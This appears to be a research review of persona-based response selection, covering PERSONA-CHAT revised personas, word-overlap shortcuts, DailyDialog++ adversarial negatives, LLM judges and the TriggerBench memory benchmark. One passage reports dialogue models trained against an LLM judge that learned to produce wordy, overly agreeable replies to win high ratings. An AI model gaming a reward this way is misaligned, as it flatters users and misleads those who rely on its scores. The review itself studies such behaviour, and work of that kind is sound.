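|---|---|
| Reddit only | 25.6% |
| PERSONA-CHAT only | 42.1% |
| Reddit, then PERSONA-CHAT | 60.7% |

Pretraining added 18.6 points, but the paper reports no PERSONA-CHAT score without a persona, so the gain from the persona is unknown. It may have been small, because the model combines the persona with the conversation before processing any candidate reply, as Profile Memory does. Gu and colleagues later got almost no benefit from revised personas with that design. Their own network, IMN, scored 63.8% without a persona, higher than the Reddit model scored with one.

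On Reddit, personas raised the model's score from 69.1% to 74.4% in a test with 100 candidates, while sentences from random users lowered it to 66.9%. But people return to the same subjects and use the same words for them, so this gain could also come largely from word overlap.

### The scores from 2019 to 2023

*Filtering before Iteratively Referring for Knowledge-Grounded Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots* (2020) describes FIRE, the successor to DIM, the 2019 model that compares each reply directly with the persona. FIRE discards persona sentences that have too little to do with the conversation, then compares the reply with the remaining ones three times, with each comparison building on the one before. Neither model is pretrained, although both start from word embeddings learned on general text.

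BERT-CRA, the best model in *Partner Matters!* by Gu and colleagues, is pretrained. It joins the persona, the conversation and one candidate reply into a single text, which BERT processes as a whole. *Using Multi-Encoder Fusion Strategies to Improve Personalized Response Selection* (2022) extends BERT-CRA with labels for the emotion in each message and for whether each persona sentence implies or contradicts the reply.

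The other three use different pretrained models. *COSPLAY* (2022) adapts GPT-2 and gives it keywords related to the persona and the partner's last message. P5, by Lee and colleagues, uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. *Learning to Memorize Entailment and Discourse Relations for Persona-Consistent Dialogues* (2023) uses BART and first trains it to write sentences that follow from a given sentence.

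| Model | No persona | Original | Revised | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIM (2019) | 63.8% | 78.8% | 70.7% | test set |
| FIRE (2020) | – | 81.6% | 74.8% | test set |
| BERT-CRA (2021) | 70.7% | 84.3% | 79.4% | test set |
| COSPLAY (2022) | – | 85.5% | 74.4% | validation set |
| Extended BERT-CRA (2022) | – | 86.6% | 81.3% | test set |
| BART model (2023) | – | 89.5% | 85.0% | probably validation set |
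| P5 (2023) | 72.4% | 87.45% | 82.79% | test set |
| P5 with a larger RoBERTa (2023) | 77.96% | 90.54% | 86.62% | test set |

These scores are not all comparable. Lee and colleagues list COSPLAY's validation scores among test scores. They also claim that P5 leads by 1.95 points with original personas and 3.39 with revised ones, but they omit the best version of the extended BERT-CRA from their table. P5 leads that version by 0.85 and 1.49 points, and the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

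The number of training runs differs too. Gu and colleagues report the best of four runs for BERT-CRA, while Lee and colleagues report single runs. We can roughly estimate the effect from FIRE's validation table, which gives a network that uses no persona a separate score under each kind of persona, 65.6% and 66.2%. Since the network ignores the persona, the difference presumably comes from random variation between training runs. If it is typical, taking the best of four runs adds perhaps half a point.

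For most of these models, the scores with original and revised personas come from separate training runs, as with DIM. FIRE uses a different filter setting for each kind of persona. P5's two fine-tuned versions must also be separate models, because they score differently when tested without a persona. *Partner Matters!* does not state which personas BERT-CRA trained on. A single model trained on original personas would probably show a wider gap between the columns.

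### How much of the rise came from the persona

The persona gain removes the part of each score that a model can get from the conversation alone.

| Model | Gain with original | Gain with revised | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile Memory (2018) | 19.1 | 3.6 | 19% |
| DIM | 15.0 | 6.9 | 46% |
| FIRE (validation set) | 16.7 | 9.0 | 54% |
| BERT-CRA | 13.6 | 8.7 | 64% |
| P5 | 15.05 | 10.39 | 69% |
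| P5 with a larger RoBERTa | 12.58 | 8.66 | 69% |

For DIM and later models, chance typically shifts a retained gain by about four percentage points. The difference between BERT-CRA and P5 therefore means little, but this variation is too small to explain the rise from DIM's 46% to P5's 69%.

From Profile Memory to P5, hits@1 with revised personas rose by 47.4 points. Hits@1 without a persona rose by 40.6 points, so better use of the conversation accounts for about six-sevenths of the progress. With original personas, hits@1 rose by more than 36 points, but the gain from adding the persona fell by four points.

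Gains in points somewhat understate what the later models learned about personas, because a model that does well from the conversation alone has fewer errors left to correct. Without a persona, P5 was wrong on 27.6% of turns. The revised persona reduced its errors by 38%, compared with only 5% for Profile Memory. The retained gain avoids this problem because both gains are measured from the same score without a persona.

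Comparing raw scores across models can also lead to unfair conclusions. Lee and colleagues' RoBERTa model scored 72.4% without any persona, close to or above the scores of several earlier models with revised personas. They concluded that models such as FIRE and COSPLAY had not made good use of revised personas. But FIRE started from a network that was worse at reading conversations, and the revised persona raised its score by nine points. Measuring how well a model uses a persona requires comparing its scores with and without one.

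### Choosing a reply from the revised persona alone

The FIRE paper also reports results for a network given the persona and the 20 candidates but none of the conversation. Unlike the similar test in *Partner Matters!*, this one covers the revised personas too. On the validation set, the network scored 51.6% with original personas and 34.3% with revised ones.

A network without pretraining could find the correct reply from the revised persona alone on about a third of turns. Its advantage over guessing was 63% as large as with the original persona. Leftover word overlap probably explains only a small part of this advantage, since the tf-idf baseline scored only 2.6 points higher with the speaker's own revised persona than with the partner's.

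### Why pretraining was not enough

Gu and colleagues tried four ways of giving BERT the original persona. Hits@1 rose by 0.4 or 0.5 points when BERT processed the persona separately, or together with the conversation but not the reply. It rose by 11.9 points when BERT could compare the persona with the reply, and by 13.6 when BERT processed all three texts together. A pretrained model's knowledge of language is of little use here if the model doesn't process the persona and the reply together.

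With revised personas, the version that paired the persona only with the reply scored 77.1%, a retained gain of 54%. BERT-CRA's retained gain was 64%. Perhaps the conversation helps a model interpret a vague persona sentence. For example, "I enjoy working with my hands" is a better clue to a reply about a Star Trek model if the partner has just asked about hobbies.

COSPLAY shows that progress on original personas need not carry over to revised ones. The fairest comparison is with FIRE's validation scores, which were 82.3% with original personas and 75.2% with revised ones. COSPLAY scored 3.2 points higher than FIRE with original personas (more than five standard errors) and 0.8 points lower with revised ones (about one standard error). The pattern is stronger for P²Bot, the pretrained model that Liu and colleagues presented in *You Impress Me*, which scored 81.9% with original personas,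 nearly as high as FIRE, but only 68.6% with revised ones.

COSPLAY's design may favor word overlap. During part of its training, the model talks to a copy of itself and is rewarded when keywords from the two personas, or closely related ones, appear in the conversation. This deliberately encourages it to reuse persona words. However, the reward applies to the replies it writes, while a separate classifier ranks the candidates, so the reward may not explain the ranking scores. There is also no score for COSPLAY without a persona, so how much of its gain it retained can't be calculated.

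### P5: giving personas to a model that never trained with them

Lee and colleagues started with a RoBERTa model that had learned to choose replies from PERSONA-CHAT conversations alone. P5 adds the persona at test time:

1. For each candidate reply, a second pretrained model turns the reply and every persona sentence into embeddings and computes their cosines.
2. P5 keeps the two persona sentences most similar to that candidate.
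3. It puts the question "what is your personality?" and the two sentences in front of the conversation.
4. RoBERTa scores the candidate as usual, as if the question and answer had been part of the conversation.

Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned P5 on conversations with personas and repeated the first experiment with a RoBERTa trained on DailyDialog, a different collection of everyday conversations. The table gives the persona gain for each version.

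| Version of P5 | Original | Revised | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona training | 7.71 | 1.04 | 13% |
| No persona training, larger RoBERTa | 7.17 | 1.65 | 23% |
| No persona training, DailyDialog only | 15.44 | 5.73 | 37% |
| Fine-tuned with personas | 15.05 | 10.39 | 69% |

In the first three rows, the same model was tested on both kinds of persona and trained on neither, so differences in training can't explain the gap. The model was trained only on conversations, where a good reply often repeats words from earlier messages. It probably treated the persona sentences like earlier messages, which works much better when they share words with the reply. The revised personas also lost some detail, which must account for part of the gap.

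The DailyDialog version scored only 44.5% without a persona, so even a vague hint could correct many of its mistakes. This may be why it kept more of its gain than the better models above it in the table.

Lee and colleagues' simpler method, which adds a similarity score to RoBERTa's own score, supports the same conclusion. They chose the weight of the similarity score by experiment, settling on 0.5 for original personas and 0.05 for revised ones. If one candidate's similarity to the persona is 0.2 higher than another's, it gets an extra 0.1 in the final score with original personas but only 0.01 with revised ones, which can decide little more than near-ties. The similarity scores for revised personas were evidently so unreliable that a larger weight would have made the results worse.

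Fine-tuning with personas doubled P5's gain with original personas and increased its gain with revised ones tenfold. RoBERTa had presumably learned in pretraining that turtles are reptiles and that accountants count things. If so, fine-tuning mainly taught it to apply such knowledge when choosing a reply. But fine-tuning also trained the model on the style of the revised personas. Training on one kind of persona and testing on the other would have helped to separate the two effects, but Lee and colleagues did not do this.

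The estimate of 69% depends little on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is instead the fine-tuned models' own scores without a persona, which are lower, the gains are 19.3 and 12.4 points, so 64% of the gain is retained.

### The gap in predicting words

Researchers who used generative models also reported perplexity with both the original and revised personas. The ratio of the two perplexities shows how much more probable each word of the human reply is, on average, with the original persona than with the revised one.

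| Model | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, revised | Advantage of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Profile Memory (2018) | 34.54 | 38.21 | 11% |
| P²Bot (2020) | 15.12 | 18.89 | 25% |
| COSPLAY (2022) | 16.77 | 19.92 | 19% |
| BART model (2023) | 10.99 | 13.42 | 22% |

The pretrained models predict replies far better than earlier models with either kind of persona, but the advantage of the original persona has roughly doubled. The figures aren't exactly comparable, since newer models usually split rare words into pieces and count each piece separately. That would normally understate the later advantages by spreading the difference for one word over several pieces.

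This doesn't mean that the newer models are worse at understanding language. A better model can make better use of the name Timothy when the persona mentions it, but no knowledge of language would let it predict the name from "Reptiles make good pets." In the ranking test, however, the fact that the speaker likes reptiles may be enough to identify the reply about Timothy.

### How much of the gap is left to close

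A retained gain of 69% may be close to the limit. Of the 27 published revisions, 11 roughly kept the original sentence's meaning. If those 11 were as useful as the originals and the other 16 were half as useful, even an ideal model would retain only about 70% of the gain. The figure of one half is a guess, and the published pairs are not a random sample. Still, using the larger RoBERTa raised P5's score with revised personas by 3.8 points without raising its retained gain, as would be expected if the revisions had removed the missing information.

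The larger model may instead rely on shared words as much as the smaller one does. Human scores with both kinds of persona would help decide between these explanations. A test in which word overlap points to the wrong answer would be more direct, and researchers have built such tests for other language tasks.

### Model size, training time and overlap outside dialogue

In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar tested pretrained models on pairs of texts that share nearly all their words. They divided the pairs into those where the overlap suggests the right answer and those where it suggests the wrong one. Their measure of reliance on overlap is

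HEUR = accuracy when overlap suggests the right answer − accuracy when it suggests the wrong one.

A model that always follows the overlap scores 100 (100 − 0), and one that does equally well on both kinds of pair scores 0.

They used three tasks. In the first, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the second, it judges whether two questions mean the same, using pairs from *PAWS*. In the third, it judges whether a passage answers a question. Workers rewrote these questions to use more of the passage's words, the reverse of what the PERSONA-CHAT workers did. The table shows the median HEUR of six runs after one and six passes through the training data.

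| Task | Model | One pass | Six passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence follow? | BERT, base | 93.7 | 18.5 |
| Does the sentence follow? | RoBERTa, base | 89.7 | 21.2 |
| Does the sentence follow? | RoBERTa, large | 18.4 | 4.2 |
| Do the questions mean the same? | ELECTRA, base | 71.8 | 54.4 |
| Do the questions mean the same? | ELECTRA, large | 74.5 | 51.7 |
| Does the passage answer the question? | ELECTRA, base | 37.1 | 35.9 |
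| Does the passage answer the question? | ELECTRA, large | 18.1 | 18.8 |

Larger models and longer training usually reduced HEUR. However, model size made little difference for ELECTRA, another pretrained model, on the *PAWS* questions, and longer training made almost no difference on the passages.

A low HEUR does not by itself show that a model is good at the task. After six passes, the smaller BERT was right on 62.0% of the pairs where overlap helped and 43.5% of those where it misled, an average of about 53%, barely above chance. It had stopped relying on overlap but had not learned a good replacement. The large RoBERTa scored 99.6% and 92.4% on the same two groups. Even the best model answered only 56.6% of the *PAWS* questions correctly, fewer than a program that always answers "no".

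Ordinary test scores barely reflected these changes. After one pass, the large RoBERTa scored only 1.9 points higher than the smaller one on ordinary sentence pairs, but its HEUR was 71 points lower. Two dialogue models with similar hits@1 could differ just as much in how heavily they rely on shared words.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from the rare training examples that contradict the shortcut. Their evidence comes from 3,000 new sentences. The large RoBERTa's perplexity was 33% lower than the smaller one's on the least probable sentences, but only 8% lower on the most probable. If they are right, size may help less on PERSONA-CHAT. Few of its random distractors share distinctive words with the persona, so a large model has few counterexamples to learn from.

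### Large language models and revised personas

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report hits@1 for a large language model with both original and revised personas. Recent work on these datasets mostly evaluates generated replies. Saggar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, *From Persona to Person* (2025) tested GPT-4, and *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation* (2026) measured how much Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 overuse the persona. *Learning Retrieval Augmentation for Personalized Dialogue Generation* (2024), the paper on the story-based system LAPDOG, used the revised personas, but also only to evaluate generated replies.

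The experiment would be easy to run because the dataset is public. But the dataset is old enough that a large language model's pretraining data may include the test dialogues, possibly next to their original personas. Researchers would need to check for this, for example by testing whether the model can complete a dialogue from its first few messages.

Readers could also mistake ConvAI2 scores for results on revised personas. Saggar and colleagues describe ConvAI2 as an extension of PERSONA-CHAT with rephrased, generalized and specialized persona sentences, but the competition's leaderboard used the original personas. A ConvAI2 score is evidence about revised personas only if the paper reporting it states that it used them.

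## Wrong replies that share words with the conversation

Revised personas test for word matching by removing shared words from the persona, and the reverse test adds shared words to the wrong replies. A high-overlap wrong reply, which papers call an adversarial negative response, repeats words from the conversation but doesn't fit it, so a model that chooses by overlap will tend to pick it. Most of this research uses conversations without personas, but the shortcut is much the same. Researchers have also trained models on such replies, but as with training on revised personas, it is unclear whether the models learned meaning or only what the new data looks like.

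### What random wrong replies teach

In training, models can usually reject random wrong replies by topic alone, so they learn little about how to reject a reply that is on topic but answers a different question.

In *PNEG*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), a different group from the one behind P5, show how strong this cue is. They used a pretrained model to measure how similar replies were to their conversations. The average was 0.256 for good replies, 0.078 for random ones, and 0.242 for wrong replies that people had written to share words with the conversation. If the similarities follow a normal distribution with the reported spread, a good reply is more similar to the conversation than a random reply about 82% of the time, but more similar than a human-written wrong reply only about 52% of the time.

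### DailyDialog++

The human-written replies come from DailyDialog++, which extends DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) presents the dataset. It has 19,071 conversations, some of them parts of longer ones. Each has five good replies, and 11,429 also have five high-overlap wrong replies. To write the wrong replies, people chose words from the conversation and used those words or related ones, such as synonyms and homonyms. Two other people checked each wrong reply, and one more made a final check.

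In one conversation, a speaker calls doing 30 push-ups a minute "a piece of cake" and the other doesn't believe it. One good reply is "Start your timer, here we go", which shares no content word with the conversation. One wrong reply is "Push up the window and look out for a minute".

Sai and colleagues tested models that label each reply as good or bad. Half of the test replies were good, so guessing would score 50%. Their best model, DEB, is a version of BERT that they trained on about 650 million Reddit exchanges and then on DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies. It scored 88.3% when the wrong replies were random and 66.8% when they shared many words with the conversation, because it accepted more than half of those as good.

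The Reddit training helped little with this problem. Before the final training on DailyDialog++, it had raised BERT's score from 72.7% to 84.2% on the random test, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% on the high-overlap test. The wrong replies in the Reddit data were random too, so the extra examples mostly gave the model more practice with the same cue.

DEB also accepted many replies that made no sense. It accepted 87.9% of the good replies as written, 60.0% when the researchers reversed the word order, and 60.1% when they kept only the nouns.

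### Seven ways to be on topic and wrong

Paying people to write wrong replies is expensive, so Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, looked for ways to generate them. They first examined unsuitable replies from people and from dialogue models, and sorted the errors into seven categories:

| Error | Message | Wrong reply |
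|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | "I am so happy that you are doing okay." | "My friend is always happy." |
| Wrong time | "What are you going to do on Monday?" | "Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary." |
| Contradictory or stray detail | "Did you enjoy your stay?" | "I enjoyed the concert a lot." |
| Wrong speaker | "What starting salary would you expect here?" | "If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary." |
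| Doesn't address the message | "What would you like for main course sir?" | "I know very well how to make noodles" (shortened) |
| Wrong kind of response | "I can't find the paper clips." | "Ok, great work." |
| Poor language | "Do you have mixed drinks available here?" | "This order is divided by 16 divided for main main ones of order." (shortened) |

Some of these replies share a topic with the message but no content words, and the one about the paper clips hardly shares a topic. The categories therefore cover more than word overlap. A model that interpreted the words correctly but did not track who was speaking could still accept the reply about overtime pay.

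### Two ways to generate wrong replies

The first method, mask-and-fill, damages a sentence that belongs with the conversation:

1. It takes a correct reply, an earlier message from the conversation, or a similar reply from elsewhere in the data.
2. It blanks out at least two randomly chosen stretches of text, which can be words, phrases or whole sentences.
3. A version of the language model GPT-2, trained to fill such blanks using the right conversation, now fills them using a random one.
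4. A second GPT-2 model scores several versions for fluency, and the method keeps the best.

In the paper's example, a reply about enjoying a hotel stay becomes one about enjoying "the marriage". The new reply could still be a good one by accident. To make this less likely, the method never puts the original words back, makes closely related words 100 times less probable, and discards versions that differ from the original by fewer than two content words.

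The keyword-guided method writes a new sentence:

1. GPT-2 learns to write a reply from a conversation and a few keywords that the reply should contain.
2. To make a wrong reply, the method picks one to three keywords from the target conversation.
3. It gives GPT-2 those keywords with a different, random conversation.

For the question "How long did it take you to get your license?", the method took the keyword "license" and supplied a conversation about visiting a park. GPT-2 then wrote the wrong reply, "We will bring our license and documents." In a variant called Key-sem, each keyword has a 50% chance of being swapped for a word with a similar embedding, such as "holidays" for "christmas", so some wrong replies contain words related to those in the conversation instead of the same words.

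### What the training changed

Gupta and colleagues trained BERT on DailyDialog++ with random wrong replies. Most versions also included five other wrong replies per conversation. One comparison used BM25, a word-matching formula related to tf-idf, to find existing replies that resembled the conversation. Another made simple edits to good replies, such as swapping names or adding "not". The table shows the percentage of replies that BERT labeled correctly, averaged over five training runs.

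| Wrong replies added in training | Random test | High-overlap test |
|---|---|---|
| None (random only) | 89.34% | 77.82% |
| Simple edits | 88.60% | 77.23% |
| BM25 | 87.68% | 84.42% |
| Key-sem | 89.31% | 87.02% |
| Mask-and-fill | 88.32% | 87.45% |
| Human-written | 88.04% | 91.22% |

Human-written replies raised the high-overlap score by 13.4 points. Mask-and-fill achieved 72% of that gain. BM25 achieved about half, although it only retrieves sentences that share words with the conversation.

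Scores on the random test fell by 1.3 points with human-written replies and by 1.0 with mask-and-fill. With 11,420 test replies, chance typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 0.4 points, so these drops are small but probably real. Gupta and colleagues point out that similarity to the conversation helps identify the correct reply on the random test. A model that has learned to rely on it less should therefore score slightly lower there, much as DIM seemed to score slightly lower with original personas after training on revised ones.

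### An earlier message among the candidates

PERSONA-CHAT has no human-written high-overlap replies, so Gupta and colleagues used a test from *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* (2020). Like the parrot test at ConvAI2, it adds a message from the conversation to the candidates, but the message can come from any earlier point. In the 2020 paper, models based on BERT and ELECTRA did about equally well on the ordinary test, but the ELECTRA models scored about 10 points higher than the BERT models when the message was added.

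Gupta and colleagues ranked 10 candidates: the correct reply, the earlier message and eight random replies. Their printed results contain an error. For BERT trained on random wrong replies, the table gives an R@1 (hits@1 as a fraction) of 0.905 and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.820, but mean reciprocal rank can't be lower than R@1. A correct reply ranked first adds 1 to both totals, while one ranked lower adds only to the reciprocal-rank total.

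The columns appear to be swapped, both here and in the BERT and ELECTRA rows for DailyDialog++. But swapping them back doesn't repair every row. A correct reply that misses first place can at best be second, so

mean reciprocal rank ≤ R@1 + (1 − R@1)/2.

If the two printed figures for the same model were swapped on the PERSONA-CHAT test without the inserted message, R@1 would be 0.914. The mean reciprocal rank could then be at most 0.957, but the other printed figure is 0.963.

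The exact values are therefore unreliable, though the order of the methods may still be right. Mask-and-fill came first in both columns of the test with the inserted message. According to the paper's caption, both of the paper's methods beat all the others, but Key-sem was slightly behind BM25 in both columns.

Lee, Park and colleagues ran a similar test with six candidate replies and also tried wrong replies written by the language model GPT-3. They don't name the measure in their table, but it is apparently hits@1.

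| Wrong replies in training | Random test | With an earlier message |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 81.5% | 31.6% |
| BM25 | 71.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3 | 77.4% | 68.4% |

The model trained on random replies lost 50 points when an earlier message was among the candidates. This is the clearest sign that pretrained models were still using similarity as a shortcut on PERSONA-CHAT, though a copied message resembles the conversation in meaning as well as in words. The remedy also lowered scores more here, by 4.1 points with GPT-3's replies and 9.7 with BM25's.

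Some methods' training also included wrong replies of this kind. Mask-and-fill works partly by altering earlier messages, and BM25 can return one unchanged. One of the BM25 replies that Lee, Park and colleagues print is a word-for-word copy of a message in the conversation.

Key-sem had a different problem. Many of its keywords came from the persona because the researchers had put the persona in front of the conversation. Gupta and colleagues believe this is why Key-sem did worse than mask-and-fill, since its wrong replies resembled the persona more than the conversation. But such replies may be what a model needs to learn that repeating a persona word doesn't make a reply correct. Testing the trained models with revised personas would have shown whether they learned this.

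### Better judgment, or familiarity with the test?

The same group wrote the high-overlap replies for training and testing, following the same instructions. A model could therefore improve by learning what these replies look like. They average 13.8 words, compared with 10.1 for the good replies. Some are also oddly impersonal. In a conversation where someone proposes marriage, one wrong reply is "Follow these five tips, and you'll write a winning project proposal every time." A model might recognize it as wrong without reading the conversation.

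A direct check would be to train a model on the replies alone. Any score well above 50% on the high-overlap test would have to come from how people wrote the replies, because the model would have no access to the conversation.

Sai and colleagues provide indirect evidence by varying the wrong replies used in training. Besides DEB, the table includes RUBER-Large, an older type of network with much less pretraining.

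| Model | Wrong replies in training | Random test | High-overlap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | High-overlap | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |
| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | High-overlap | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

After training only on high-overlap wrong replies, RUBER-Large handled them very well but did poorly with random ones, which should be easier. A model that had learned to judge whether a reply fits would have handled both, so RUBER-Large must have learned something specific to the high-overlap replies, perhaps their style or that overlap is a sign of a wrong reply. DEB lost only about two points on the random test, so what it learned was more general.

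Adding high-overlap replies for only about 100 conversations to DEB's training data raised the share of such replies that it rejected from 45.6% to 70.9%. As in the earlier experiments with 100 examples of a difficult test, the model probably learned only a simple adjustment, such as giving similarity less weight or recognizing a few of the writers' habits.

On the high-overlap test, BERT did nearly as well after training with GPT-3's wrong replies as with human-written ones. Lee, Park and colleagues showed GPT-3 two sets of human-written examples and asked it for irrelevant replies containing keywords from the conversation. BERT's hits@1 was 67.4% after training with random replies, 85.6% with mask-and-fill, 93.7% with GPT-3's replies and 95.4% with human-written ones.

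In a separate experiment, the high-overlap score was 92.8% when GPT-3 saw two examples and 84.1% when it saw none. Style may not explain all of this difference. Without examples, GPT-3 often wrote good replies when it was supposed to write wrong ones, and training a model to reject good replies should lower its scores on every test. The score on the random test also fell, from 85.9% to 79.9%.

A fairer test uses wrong replies from another source. *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* (2021) presents 2,220 Korean test cases that its researchers wrote by hand, because earlier automatic tests had mostly copied words from the conversation. In *SLIDE* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a small model trained on DailyDialog++ scored 88% on that dataset and only five points lower, 83%, on PERSONA-CHAT conversations with replies written by GPT-4.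 But GPT-4 had worked from example replies and instructions much like those given to the DailyDialog++ writers, so its replies may have had a similar style.

The most useful evidence comes from replies that weren't written to mislead. Gupta and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,500 replies, mostly written by dialogue models, and compared the ratings with scores from their trained BERT models.

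| Wrong replies added in training | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| None (random only) | 0.296 |
| Simple edits | 0.324 |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.338 |
| Human-written | 0.348 |
| Key-sem | 0.382 |

Human-written replies no longer had an advantage here, and simple edits helped somewhat, though they had not helped at all on the high-overlap test. The high-overlap test is evidently a poor guide to how well a model judges ordinary mistakes. Training on high-overlap replies seems to improve that judgment, but by much less than the rise from 78% to 91% suggests.

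### Language models as judges

Researchers now often ask a large language model to rate dialogue without training it for the task. Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini on the good and high-overlap wrong replies in DailyDialog++. Their 2025 paper, in *DRE*, repeated those figures and added Claude 3. The last row shows their own small model, which they trained on the dataset.

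| Judge | Good replies accepted | High-overlap wrong replies rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59.4% | 91.0% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4 | 80.4% | 97.4% | 88.9% |
| Gemini | 80.6% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude 3 | 80.8% | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Small trained model | 91.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% |

The large models seldom accepted wrong replies that shared words with the conversation, but they also rejected many good replies. Strictness may explain part of their success with wrong replies, since a model that rejected everything would score 100% on them. The clearest example is GPT-3.5, which rejected four in ten good replies. The dataset has also been public since 2020, so some of it may have been in the models' training data.

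In one conversation, a speaker explains when the Dragon Boat Festival takes place, and the other replies, "I did not hear about that." People rated the reply 4.70 out of 5, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each with two prompts, gave it between 2.25 and 2.75. The models that Gupta and colleagues trained similarly underrated indirect answers, such as "It is supposed to rain this week" in reply to a concert invitation.

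The prompt can affect a wrong reply's score as much as the model does. In an argument about who would look after a pet, the wrong reply was "Will you look after me once I get old?" GPT-3.5 scored it 4.00 with one prompt and 1.25 with another, while people gave it 2.00.

A judge that rejects clumsy wrong replies can still be unsafe to train against. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trained models on DailyDialog with a language model's ratings as the reward. The models learned to write wordy, overly agreeable replies that the judge rated highly, and they gave much lower probability to what people had said. The paper lists "surface-level coherence" among the things the judge rewarded.

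No one seems to have published scores on high-overlap wrong replies for judges from 2026, but researchers check these judges in other ways. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) uses Claude Opus 5 to judge conversations between speech models and repeats every judgment with Sonnet 5. The two judges' scores differed by 0.04 on average and ranked the models in the same order. Because two models from one company could share a weakness, the researchers also compared both judges with five human experts.

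DailyDialog++ could show whether shared words still influence such judges, because it has good replies, random wrong replies and high-overlap wrong replies for the same conversations. A judge that relied on overlap would reject random wrong replies more often than high-overlap ones. It would also reject good replies more often when they share few words with the conversation. The scores for GPT-4 and the others don't settle this, because the researchers report no results for random wrong replies and don't divide the good replies by overlap.

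## Testing large language models without shared words, 2025 and 2026

Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test whether large language models can link a fact with a later message or question that uses different words. Suppose a user tells an assistant "I put my cello in the trunk of the taxi" and later writes "We just pulled up to my building. Finally home." The two messages share no content words, but a helpful assistant would connect them and mention the cello. This is much like connecting a revised persona with a reply.

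A model can fail such a test for three reasons. It may not find the earlier message in the conversation. It may lack the knowledge that links the two messages, for example that a taxi drives off once the passenger gets out. Or it may find the message and have the knowledge but not apply them, because nobody asked about the earlier message. A single score doesn't show which reason applies, but some of the newer benchmarks include comparisons that can.

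### TriggerBench: reminders that nobody asked for

The cello example comes from the benchmark in *TriggerBench*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who are not the group that made PERSONA-CHAT. In each of its 488 scenarios, the user mentions a fact or rule early on, the conversation moves to other things, and a later message makes that fact or rule relevant. The model passes if its reply includes the right reminder. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory, as opposed to the retrospective memory needed to answer a question about the past.

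The scenarios fall into five categories:

| Category | Scenarios | Earlier message | Later message |
|---|---|---|---|
| State tracking | 108 | Will share a screen with a client | About to open a personal banking page |
| Temporal grounding | 143 | At 13:30: cell samples must go in the centrifuge in 45 minutes | At 14:08: going to get lunch |
| Logical adherence | 133 | No takeout order over 50 dollars for two weeks | Wants to order sushi for 85 dollars |
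| Attention recovery | 56 | Stops writing a performance review to help a cousin with a math problem | Has finished explaining the problem |
| Safe coding | 48 | Has switched off an administrator check while testing | Wants to release the software |

Every scenario has a second version in which the later message also contains an unrelated request, such as a question about high-protein foods. Three of the categories have a third version in which no reminder is needed, for example because the user has already stopped sharing the screen. There are 1,265 tests in total. The conversations average about 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the researchers made longer ones of about 40,000 tokens by inserting unrelated material before the final message.

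Researchers wrote 82 scenarios by hand and had a language model produce more. Each scenario had to pass two checks. GPT-4.1 had to give the reminder when given only the two relevant messages, and it had to fail in all five attempts when given only the later one. The second check removed scenarios that a model could solve by common sense alone.

The first check shows that GPT-4.1 had the knowledge to link the messages in every remaining scenario. This rules out missing knowledge, one of the three causes of failure, as the reason it failed in full conversations. PERSONA-CHAT never had a check of this kind, so lost meaning could explain part of the drop on revised personas.

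### Jaccard overlap

To measure how many words the two messages share, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used the Jaccard coefficient. If A and B are the sets of different content words in two texts,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of words in both texts divided by the number of words in either. It runs from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (the same set of words). The researchers left out common words and words of fewer than four letters.

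In the takeout scenario, the sentence that sets the 50-dollar limit has eight content words if "must" and "more" count as common words: place, single, takeout, order, costs, dollars, following and weeks. The later request, "Help me place an order for the Deluxe Sushi Platter for 85 dollars", has seven: help, place, order, deluxe, sushi, platter and dollars. The two sentences share three of their 12 distinct content words, so J is 3/12, or 0.25. The messages about the cello and the building score 0.

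The average word overlap was 0.005 or less in state tracking, temporal grounding and attention recovery, where at least 94% of message pairs share no content words. It was 0.021 in safe coding and 0.139 in logical adherence, where a request that breaks a rule naturally mentions the same things as the rule.

### Results by model

GPT-4o judged whether each reply contained the reminder. It agreed with two human annotators on 94.2% and 93.3% of a sample of 104 replies. The table shows the percentage of correct replies in the short conversations. In the last column, a correct reply gives no reminder.

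| Model | Reminder needed | Reminder needed, plus another request | No reminder needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 49.8% | 13.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.9% | 22.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4% | 36.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 68.9% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 92.8% | 64.1% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 89.8% | 64.6% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 98.2% | 91.6% | 43.9% |

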